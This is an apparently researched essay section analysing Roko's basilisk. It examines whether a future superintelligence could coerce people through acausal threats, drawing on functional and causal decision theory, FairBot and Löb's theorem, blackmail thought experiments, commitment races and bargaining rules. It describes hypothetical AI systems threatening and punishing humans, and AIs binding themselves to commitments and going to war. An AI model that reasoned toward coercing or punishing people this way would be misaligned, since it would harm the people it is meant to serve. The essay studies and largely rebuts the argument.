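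That is strange, but choosing policies can require it. Soares and Fallenstein say that such an agent behaves as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing an event or is only part of someone's prediction of what it would do. By the same logic, a superintelligence would choose as if it might be the calculation in a donor's head. Soares and Fallenstein also say that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different answer, so it is hard to say what an AI of this kind would conclude about a donor who had only a rough idea of it.

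It is also hard to predict which theory a superintelligence would use. Assuming that it would adopt the best one doesn't help, because each theory has its own standard for what counts as best. By CDT's standard, caring about influence on the past is useless, so an AI that began with CDT would have no reason to start, while an AI that began with a logical theory would have no reason to stop. Parfit reports a similar objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest recommends replacing itself with his own theory. Kagan replied that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation counts for nothing.

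People could also ensure the punishment by deliberately building an AI to carry it out. Kavka mentions machines programmed to retaliate automatically as one way to make a threat believable. A group that announced plans for such a machine would be making an ordinary threat, with a message and a sender. People could respond as they do to other criminal threats, for instance by stopping the group.

### Could a benevolent AI punish anyone?

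Roko's AI was supposed to act in humanity's interests, so the suffering of the people it punished would count against punishing them. Roko thought the benefits of creating the AI sooner could still outweigh that suffering.

A utilitarian AI deciding case by case would not punish anyone who had failed to donate, because by the time it exists, punishment would add suffering and save nobody. Kavka describes this predicament in his discussion of nuclear weapons. A utilitarian may have a duty to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents disaster. But she may be unable to form that intention while remaining a rational utilitarian, because she knows that retaliating would do only harm. Roko's argument therefore needs a utilitarian AI that chooses the best policy and follows it even when the act itself makes things worse.

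Kavka thinks the difficulty goes beyond utilitarianism. He argues that no rational and morally good person can intend to do what she knows she will have conclusive moral reasons not to do. If everything depends on her having that intention, she may have to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that leaves her caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. He accepts that it could be right for her to try. A benevolent AI could not corrupt itself before it existed, so its builders would have to corrupt it for this method to influence its creation.

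Kavka's defence of deterrent threats would not cover Roko's AI in any case. He applies it only where a great deal of harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice without the threat, and there is at most a small risk of having to carry out something evil. He thinks it highly questionable to do one person a serious injustice to benefit others. The nation in his example is trying to prevent an unjust attack, whereas a donor who keeps part of her income has attacked nobody. Roko also imagined the AI punishing perhaps half of the people who had been trying to help, which is far more than a small risk.

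Yudkowsky denies that an AI acting on people's better-informed wishes, as CEV requires, would punish anyone. He points out that blackmail and cruelty conflict with common human values. *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying there is about zero probability that a Friendly AI would treat people this way.

Nobody can run the proposal to check this. Well-informed people might agree to some penalties for failing to help, such as laws that punish bystanders who ignore an emergency. But those laws are public, they usually require only modest help, and the people they bind can help change them. It is much harder to see why people would agree to a severe penalty for giving away less than their entire disposable income, when only those who had guessed the penalty would know about it.

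A benevolent AI might also have a gentler way to encourage donations: it could adopt a policy of rewarding people who had helped. Like the punishment, the reward would have to influence donors through prediction, so it would face the same doubts about whether people's expectations depended on the AI's real policy. But if those doubts could be answered, the reward would be better than the punishment by the AI's own values, because it would do someone good. The incentive might be weak, since donors would expect a benevolent AI to treat everyone well.

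Yudkowsky also answered that if he had expected a particular design to punish people, he would "just build a different AI instead". Roko had wanted the institute to change the design too, so both agreed that builders should reject an AI that would behave like this. If builders can foresee the policy and choose another design, the policy makes the AI less likely to exist, so an AI that chose policies for the reasons Roko described would have grounds not to adopt it. This protection would fail if builders created a superintelligence without understanding how it would decide, but donors would then have even less chance of predicting what it would do.

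## Can people know enough about a future AI for its threat to reach them?

Roko's argument works only if people's expectations track what the AI would do, meaning they are more likely to expect punishment from an AI that would really punish them than from one that would not. A small model shows how much difference this tracking makes.

Suppose a person expects punishment with probability *q*₁ if the AI really would punish her for refusing to help, and with probability *q*₀ if it would not. When she expects punishment she helps with probability *a*, and otherwise she keeps her money. She then helps with probability *a* × *q*₁ if the AI would punish and *a* × *q*₀ if it would not, so the AI's real policy changes her conduct by

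*a* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The difference *q*₁ − *q*₀ measures tracking. The figures for people in this table are invented to show how the model works:

| Who is predicting the AI | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | *a* | Effect of the AI's real policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that reads the AI's code and gives in to real threats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 percentage points |
| A frightened person imagining an AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | None |
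| A sceptical person imagining an AI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | None |
| A person with a slight insight into the real AI | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.05 percentage points |

The frightened person helps 45% of the time and the sceptic 0.5%. But the AI has no more reason to punish one than the other, because neither would have acted differently if it had a different policy.

### Programs that read each other's code

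Computer programs can track each other perfectly, and game theorists have studied this since the 1980s. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. In a version that Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

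One such program, IsMeBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of IsMeBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining IsMeBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair like this a program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing programs while the others keep theirs.

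This cooperation is fragile because adding a comment to one copy of the code makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't.

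Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect both to defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them got it right at first.

Let *p* be the statement "the two FairBots cooperate". Given their code, if *p* has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. So the programs can prove the statement "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true". By Löb's theorem, a system of arithmetic that can prove a statement of this form can also prove *p*. A proof of *p* therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

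A real computer cannot search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch showed that the result still holds for programs that limit their search, if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the result has since been checked by computer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using Lean, software that verifies proofs.

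Each of these programs needs exact knowledge of its opponent:

| Program | What it must know | What it must establish before cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| IsMeBot | Its own code and its opponent's | The two are identical |
| FairBot | Its own code and its opponent's | A proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| PrudentBot | Its own code and its opponent's | The same proof, and a second proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects |

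Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit programs that cooperate with everyone, which FairBot does not do. All three programs defect by default when they cannot establish what they need in order to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues examined a program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It always loses to their version of FairBot, cooperating while FairBot defects. A person who gives in to every threat she cannot disprove has much the same weakness. She gives in whether or not the threat is real, so her *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 1.

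For an acausal threat to work the way FairBot's cooperation does, the donor would have to establish that the AI would punish her if she refused and leave her alone if she paid. The AI would have to establish that her decision depended on this policy, and that she would have kept her money under a different one.

Critch calls access to each other's source code "an extreme scenario for two humans", though it is trivial for computers. Barasz and colleagues say that their results have no direct implications for dealings between people, who can't read each other nearly as reliably as programs can by exchanging code. A donor thinking about a superintelligence decades before anyone builds it knows even less about it than two people in the same room know about each other.

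### What a person would have to know

In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become the target of this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. Under the decision theory he had proposed, even two agents who both want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can do so only if they know certain things about each other. He said there were other obstacles, which he did not disclose in case someone found a way around the ones he had described. Nobody else can judge those undisclosed obstacles, but the argument about missing knowledge does not depend on them.

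Yudkowsky's first response to Roko, in 2010, was more alarming. He warned people not to think about superintelligences "in sufficient detail" to give them a motive for blackmail, though he added that he wasn't sure he knew enough detail himself. Some readers have since worried that they have already thought about the subject too much.

The model suggests that someone who spends months imagining a future AI does not learn enough about it for its threat to reach her. She can give it a name, a history and a set of goals, but she has made these up. They would be the same whatever the real AI was like, so they do not raise *q*₁ − *q*₀. Only information that depends on the real AI's policy could raise it, and she does not get that information by thinking harder.

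Raemon, a LessWrong moderator who often hears from people frightened by the basilisk, makes a similar point. He argues that a person would have to simulate an AI in great detail to strike a specific, conditional deal with it, which might take a brain the size of a planet. He writes that a human "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count".

The size of the brain may matter less than Raemon suggests. FairBot only looks for a proof of one fact about its opponent, without simulating it. Critch argues in a later essay that proof is usually a much easier way than simulation for distant agents to reach an agreement, and Raemon cites his view. A person might be able to prove something about a program far more capable than she is, if the relevant part of its code were simple enough. But she would need the code, and even with it she might not get far, because the results so far concern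 programs a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

Another theorem covers players who can see only part of each other's programs. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always swap her program for another that looks the same to her opponent but does whatever she wants. Her opponent can't respond to the swap, so in any stable outcome where each player settles on a single program, she does whatever is best for her given what the opponent does. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only such outcomes are the stable outcomes of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect.

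The theorem is about programs, but the reasoning seems to apply to a future AI and a donor. For any AI she can imagine, there could be another that fits her picture equally well but has an extra rule never to punish anyone for what they did before it existed. She would think the same thoughts in either case, so *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and an AI whose threat she had ignored would do best to leave her alone. This argument would not apply to a threat that everyone obeyed, because the AI would never have to carry it out. But most people who have heard of Roko's threat have ignored it.

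### Could a rough prediction be enough?

A commenter on Raemon's post asked why an AI would need people to know it so well, since a policy of punishing people might be worthwhile if it made them even slightly more likely to help.

This objection is reasonable, as Newcomb's problem shows. An evidential decision theorist takes one box in that problem as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At exactly that accuracy, the predictor expects one box from 50.05% of the people who take one and from 49.95% of those who take both. This difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough to break even because the prizes are so unequal.

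The person in the table who has a slight insight into the AI also has tracking of 0.1 percentage points, and she gives in half the time when she expects punishment. The AI would gain from a policy of punishing her if her help were worth more than about 1,900 times what it would lose by carrying out the punishment. One donor's help is unlikely to be worth much to a superintelligence, but it might lose very little by punishing her, so these numbers alone are not enough to rule out a gain.

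High stakes can make up for weak tracking, but not for a complete lack of it. If *q*₁ equals *q*₀, the gain is zero however much the AI values her help. Imagining a worse punishment may make her more likely to give in, which raises *a*, but the gain is still zero because *a* is multiplied by zero.

Tracking could even be negative. Someone who pictures a superintelligence as a vengeful person or a film villain might be more likely to expect punishment from an AI that would leave her alone than from one that would punish her. The AI would then get less help if it adopted a policy of punishment. We have so little evidence about what a superintelligence would be like that nobody can say whether a tiny difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ would favour the AI.

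Roko's donors had some evidence, because they could read the proposal for CEV. Suppose that AIs built to that plan were more likely to punish people, and that people who had read it were more likely to expect punishment. People's expectations would then be correlated with the AIs' behaviour, but would not necessarily track it. The plan would be a common cause of both, like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. If an AI built to the plan had decided differently, the donors would still have read the plan and had the same fears.

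Duclaux and colleagues tested how much two programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They gave each of eight simple programs a signal about which of the eight it was facing. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how confident a program had to be that it was facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

When the programs needed only 50% confidence, full cooperation became possible once a signal comparing their behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent. A signal comparing their code had to remove only 7%. When the programs needed 80% confidence and the signal compared behaviour, every stable outcome was mutual defection with 47% of the uncertainty removed, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. Programs that required certainty had to know exactly which opponent they faced. The exact thresholds vary with how the researchers treated a few match-ups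 whose results depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

This somewhat supports the commenter, because fairly incautious programs can cooperate on quite poor information. But each program in the experiment knew how all eight of its possible opponents behaved, and it received a signal that depended on the real one. A donor has no such list of possible superintelligences and receives no signal from the one that people will eventually build.

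### Does the AI's reasoning have to be complicated?

In another reply, a LessWrong contributor accepts that nobody can model a whole superintelligence but argues that nobody needs to, because most of such a mind would have no bearing on whether it punishes people. The contributor says that the decision depends on the argument for punishing them, which is short enough for a human to follow, so someone who has understood it has already reproduced the relevant part of the AI's thinking.

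This is partly right, because FairBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself and needs to establish only one fact about them. But a person who follows the argument for punishment has learned how an AI might reason, not how a particular AI will decide. The AI could follow the same argument and reject it because of its values, the resources punishment would take, or the decision theory it uses. The contributor accepts that if the AI could discard the reasoning, the human would have been wrong to think it sound. A human who makes that mistake expects punishment from an AI that would not punish her, which raises *q*₀ and so reduces tracking.

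This reply is less worrying than Löb's theorem can make it seem, because being convinced that an AI will punish you does not make it true. The theorem appears to let two minds create an agreement just by thinking about each other. It works for FairBots because their code makes them cooperate whenever they find a proof. Even a strong belief is not a proof, and nobody knows of a future AI whose code makes it punish people who believe that it will.

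### What if the AI understands the person?

A superintelligence could perhaps use a donor's writing and other records to work out in detail what she had believed and why, even though she could never do the same for it.

In Newcomb's problem, only one side seems to need detailed knowledge of the other. The agent cannot model the predictor in any detail, but the predictor's knowledge of the agent links the agent's choice to the money in the box. In Roko's argument, the donor has to be the predictor and the AI is the agent. What she expects the AI to do is supposed to depend on its policy, just as the money depends on the agent's choice, but she has almost no information about the AI.

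The AI would learn from a detailed model of the donor what *a*, *q*₁ and *q*₀ had been, but this would not change them. If she had been frightened for reasons unrelated to its real policy, the AI would discover this and learn that punishing her could not have made her more likely to help. Better knowledge of people would also help the AI find those who had refused. That would make a threat easier to carry out, but it would not make earlier people's beliefs about the threat depend on the AI's actual policy.

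### What if the threatener is simple?

If a superintelligence is too complicated to predict, a simpler threatener might be more dangerous. A LessWrong user suggested this, giving the example of an alien of roughly human intelligence that controls a superintelligent AI and uses it to threaten people in other worlds. A person might be able to model the alien's mind even if she could not model the AI's.

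But people can easily predict a simple mind only if they know which simple mind it is. A program's single instruction could be "punish" or "do not punish", and knowing that it has only one instruction does not help anyone guess which. Other users replied that people know nothing about what aliens would want, and cannot predict even other humans very accurately. The user who raised the example conceded that the alien's demand could be almost anything, including which flavour of ice cream to order. The threatener's policy cannot steer a person towards giving it what it wants if she does not know what that is.

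People could track an AI's policy better if the AI existed in their own time. They could read what its developers publish about it and test how it behaves, and both kinds of evidence can depend on its real policy. But a program can pass every test and still behave differently in situations that the tests did not cover, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. An AI that people can question could also state its demands directly, which would make any threat an ordinary one.

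### Understanding a decision theory and acting on it

Some people who have studied logical decision theories and find them convincing fear that understanding these theories makes them vulnerable in a way that other people are not.

A person can understand a decision theory without acting on it. FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the opponent can read that code. A person who understands the proof has no such code. She might agree with every step and still act differently because she is tired, has talked to a friend, or has changed her mind. Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

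In the model, the AI's gain from punishing her depends on whether she gives in when she expects punishment. If she understands the theory perfectly but never gives in, *a* is zero, and the AI would gain nothing even if she could read its code. Other people might give in out of fear without having heard of decision theory. Their *a* would be high, but the AI would still gain nothing from punishing them unless their fear depended on its real policy.

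An AI could likewise explain a logical decision theory correctly but make its own choices in some other way, so people could not predict from its understanding of the theory how it would treat those who had refused to help.

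## Is it rational to give in to such a threat?

Suppose, despite the doubts raised so far, that the AI really would punish people who refused to help, and that people can foresee this well enough for the threat to influence them. Giving in could still be the wrong response. If Alice blackmails Bob, for example, paying may be his best act once she has made the threat, even though a policy of refusing might have kept her from making it. Decision theorists have invented blackmail cases that make this conflict clearer.

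### Mechanical blackmail

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and the target can stop it only by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. Since she does not want to incriminate herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The target then learns by letter that the program is running.

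A causal decision theorist pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because he already knows that the program is running and would rather learn that he paid than that he refused. The blackmailer can work this out in advance and so can safely blackmail either of them.

A functional decision theorist treats the prediction as depending on her decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and she loses $1,000. She refuses because the blackmailer foresees that too and never runs the program, so no letter arrives.

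A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens anyone who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If this happens 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, still less than $1,000. The functional theorist therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the program will publish everything.

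| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | What the functional theorist does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

The two policies break even when the blackmailer wrongly identifies 0.1% of refusers as people who would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which the victim should pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) So functional decision theory does not tell people to refuse every threat. The greater the harm relative to the demand, the more reliably the blackmailer must recognise refusers for refusal to be the better policy. If the harm were a million times the demand, refusal would be better only if the blackmailer were wrong about fewer than one refuser in a million.

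### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher has a virus that would cost her and the AI $150 million each. If she releases it, the AI can stop it only by paying her $100 million. She is cautious and honest, can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, and will release the virus only if she is confident the AI will pay.

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays the researcher $100 million once she has released the virus, because the virus would otherwise do it $150 million in damage. If the AI had some warning before she got hold of its code, it would rewrite itself to refuse. She would then see from the new code that it wouldn't pay, and she wouldn't release the virus.

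In retro-blackmail, the warning comes later. When the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself, the researcher already has a copy of its original code but has not yet decided whether to release the virus. She knows about this chance, so she has to predict from the original code how the AI will use it.

The AI that follows CDT turns the protection down. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that nothing it does now can affect what the copy would do. If the copy would protect itself, the researcher will not release the virus, and the AI gains nothing by protecting itself as well. If the copy would not protect itself, she will release the virus, and the AI will want to be free to pay. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an AI could be willing to spend $49 million to avoid being protected, because it expects to save $50 million by giving in.

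An AI that follows a logical decision theory treats the copy's choice and its own as one decision. If it accepts the protection, so does the copy, and the researcher does not release her virus. To get this result, the AI must recognise its link with the copy as well as choose between policies. Soares and Fallenstein say that an AI that chose policies but judged them only by their physical effects would still pay in retro-blackmail.

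They do not work out what an evidential decision theorist would do here. She would presumably accept the protection if offered it before the virus was released, since accepting would be good evidence that the researcher had predicted she would refuse to pay. But after the release, she would pay.

EDT has a different weakness, which they illustrate with a message that contains no threat. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends the AI a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains all this.

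An evidential theorist pays because paying would prove that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Someone who pays loses about $100.2 million on average, while someone who refuses loses $0.6 million.

| Case | CDT | EDT | Logical decision theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail, after the letter | Pays | Pays | Refuse, if the blackmailer predicts well enough |
| Retro-blackmail | Declines protection and pays | Not worked out | Accept protection, so no virus |
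| Message about the scandal | Refuses | Pays | Refuse |

### Refusing after the threat has been made

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that the advice to refuse is insane. He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret from coming out by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never face a situation like this again. Functional decision theory tells him not to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz does not see how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

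Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts. The two sides also measure success differently. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish refusers often do better on average when everyone is counted, including people whom blackmailers leave alone. He thinks it is fairer to compare how people do in a wide range of situations, however they got into them, but says he cannot prove that either.

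Causal and evidential theorists would both pay for a chance to bind themselves in advance to refuse mechanical blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Gauthier and Parfit debated the same question about the threatener rather than the target.

A LessWrong user, in a comment that a reader quoted to Schwarz, replies that the person reading the letter assumes she is the real target but might be the blackmailer's prediction of the target. If she decides to refuse, she is probably only a prediction, and her refusal keeps the real letter from being sent. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

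The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), with a case called Bomb. Someone has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill whoever takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to take the right one. If she had expected the person to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The person is the last one in the universe, so nobody will learn from the choice.

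Under functional decision theory, she should take the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. By this principle, she should pay $100 to live.

The decision theorist Abram Demski, who had seen a draft of the critique, replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how people end up in it. Almost everyone disposed to take the left box finds it empty and saves $100. Before the predictor acts, taking the left box is the better policy unless the person values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski thinks it is legitimate to judge the policy from that point because the problem's description includes the predictor's error rate. MacAskill doesn't think that how well a person would have done in other possible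 worlds is a compelling test.

MacAskill's own proposal is to apply CDT separately to acts and to kinds of people. Paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who refuses. Schwarz suggests changing what the person cares about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer along with herself has an ordinary reason to refuse, and blackmailers will mostly avoid her too. (Surrogate goals, a proposal for protecting AI systems from threats, also work by changing what an agent cares about.)

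Much of this disagreement matters less for Roko's basilisk, because a donor who has only imagined the AI has not received a letter. She does not know that there is a threat, and on Roko's account a threat makes sense only if people like her would give in to it. She is more like someone deciding what sort of person to be before any blackmailer has chosen a target. MacAskill and Yudkowsky could both advise her to be a person who refuses. A causal theorist would disagree if the donor were convinced that the AI would punish refusers whatever they were like.

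### What has been proved

Given the assumptions, the arithmetic in these cases is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They have not proved this. They say they know of no fair problem in which a rival does better, cannot yet define fairness precisely, and do not know whether the theory is optimal.

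Schwarz offers a counterexample. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing even miserably, so the theory tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than someone in his place who followed causal decision theory.

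The theory also lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different answer. Logic determines a procedure's output, just as it determines the sum of two numbers, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossible assumption. Schwarz points out that if the theory used this kind of reasoning, it would yield every conclusion and its opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians manage to reason about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible.

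MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator whose answers match those of a familiar one, except that it shows a minus sign only when the familiar one would not. The machine's internal workings don't determine whether it computes something different or computes the same thing in a country where a minus sign means "positive".

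He also notes that someone could predict a person's choice without modelling her reasoning, for instance from whether she is English or Scottish. Functional decision theory would then seem to treat the link between the prediction and the choice as a mere correlation. If so, someone who follows the theory should apparently pay a blackmailer who picks targets by nationality.

Demski claims that when there is only one decision-maker, updateless decision theory, a closely related theory, picks the policy with the highest expected value by that person's starting beliefs. He says this result does not extend to uncertainty about logic or to situations with several players, and blackmail involves at least two.

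Levinstein and Soares presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. People were still arguing about Bomb in 2025, when *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defended the theory against MacAskill.

### Threats against a crowd

The blackmailers in these stories study one target and make no threat if they expect the target to refuse. Many real threats go to thousands of people at once, and the sender has only a rough idea of how many will pay.

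Suppose Alice could send her demand for $1,000 to 10,000 people, and that punishing each refuser cost her $5 instead of $500. She would profit if about one person in 200 paid. If 1% of them did, she would collect $100,000 and spend $49,500 punishing the rest. One more refusal would not change her plans, so a person who refused on their own would be punished without deterring anyone.

A voting example from Yudkowsky and Soares suggests a way out. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they know that they all follow functional decision theory, each treats her own decision as settling what the others do, and everyone votes. People who reasoned alike about a threat could also refuse together, and might bring the share who give in below one in 200. But this has no effect on people who give in out of fear.

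A superintelligence that could study each person might spare those who would never have given in, because punishing them uses resources and gains no help. But if people could foresee this, more of them would commit to refusing. An AI that chose a general policy rather than deciding person by person might therefore prefer to punish everyone who refused, whatever their reasons, as long as people could accurately predict what it would do.

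### Commitment races

A policy of refusal relies on the threatener adapting to the target. A threatener could try to reverse this by committing itself before considering how the target will respond, so that the target has to adapt instead.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when both sides think this way. He calls agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, and do not care how their options came about, bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

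Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on which acts earlier in time. An agent that already knows about the other's commitment will adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. The donor lives before the AI, but that order gives neither of them an automatic advantage.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different definitions of bullying, taken from two standard formulas for a fair bargain. Many years later they meet and go to war.

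The two formulas can disagree. For example, suppose two agents are dividing $10, but the second cannot use more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution gives each agent $5, because that division maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first agent demands $6.67, the demand is fair under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but bullying under the Nash solution.

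Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence may not protect an AI from this problem, because the pressure to commit early applies before the AI is wise enough to handle it. By altering its code, an AI could also bind itself more firmly than a person can. When Kokotajlo first learned about updateless decision theory, he resolved to follow it from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

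*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed a simple defence in which an AI avoids simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

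Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents would not get caught in these races. His answer uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

A responder who accepts anything above zero will be offered very little. One who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but both get nothing if they honestly disagree about what is fair. In Yudkowsky's alternative, described in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more than a fair split. With the probability rounded to 83%, *Ultimatum game* gives his expected gain as $4.98 and hers as $3.32.

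The same rule covers larger demands. When the proposer wants to keep *d* dollars, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

The proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average in every row. Committing earlier doesn't help him, because the responder's rule depends only on how much he demands. If the two agents with different ideas of fairness used this rule, a demand for $6.67 would succeed almost three times in four, instead of always leading to a fight.

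They would still fight the rest of the time. If a proposer has irrevocably committed to demanding $6, the responder also gets only $3.33 on average, when she could have had $4 by always accepting. She takes this loss because the rule discourages other proposers from trying the same thing. The proposer might also have his own rule for punishing people who reject offers he considers fair. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in theory.

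With extortion, the fair amount to pay is nothing. By similar arithmetic, Bob could pay Alice just under one time in three without making it profitable for her to threaten people like him. If punishing him cost her only $5, he could pay just under one time in 200. The less a threatener gives up by punishing, the closer the rule comes to never paying. A superintelligence might be able to punish someone using almost none of its resources, so against its threats this rule would differ little in practice from flat refusal.

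### Telling a threat from an offer

Someone who refuses all threats still has to distinguish them from conditional proposals she would want to accept, such as an employer's offer to pay only the people who come to work. Baumann separates threats from trade by comparing the proposal with a baseline, meaning what would happen by default, but nobody has found a generally accepted way to set that baseline. If two people are splitting $10 and one says "take $1 or we both get nothing", he is offering the other a dollar if she started with nothing, but threatening to destroy her $5 if half the money was already hers.

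A natural baseline is what the other party would have done otherwise, but the other party may be able to manipulate that. Suppose Alice becomes known for pressing buttons because she enjoys it, then tells Bob that she will spare him for $1,000. Compared with what she was about to do, paying leaves him $9,000 better off. If she took up the habit only because people pay her to stop, her offer is a disguised threat, and Bob would do well to refuse as a policy. If she really enjoys it, refusing won't deter her, and he will lose everything he has.

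It might be better to ask what Alice would do if she expected nobody ever to give in. To answer that, Bob has to know why she behaves as she does. An agent of the kind Kokotajlo describes would never ask, because it ignores how its options came about. When the two sides only predict each other, Bob also needs an account of what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different output, and that account is missing.

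The baseline for Roko's AI is fairly clear. A benevolent AI that expected no extra donations would have no reason to harm anyone for failing to donate, so the punishment serves only to extract money. A milder version, in which the AI helps its donors first and makes everyone else wait, is harder to classify as a threat. Those who waited would be no worse off than if nobody had built the AI, but worse off than under an AI that treated everyone alike. Someone who had resolved to refuse every threat from a future AI would have to choose between these baselines before she could tell whether her policy applied.

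## How much would a person risk by ignoring the threat?

Someone who resolves to refuse every threat may still want to know what she risks if she has misjudged the situation. That depends on how likely an AI is to punish her for refusing and how much less likely punishment would be if she gave in. It also depends on whether the punishment would happen to her at all, since she may die long before anyone builds the AI. These are the fourth and fifth conditions of Roko's argument, which require the AI's demand to stand out from those of rival AIs and the punishment to reach the person threatened.

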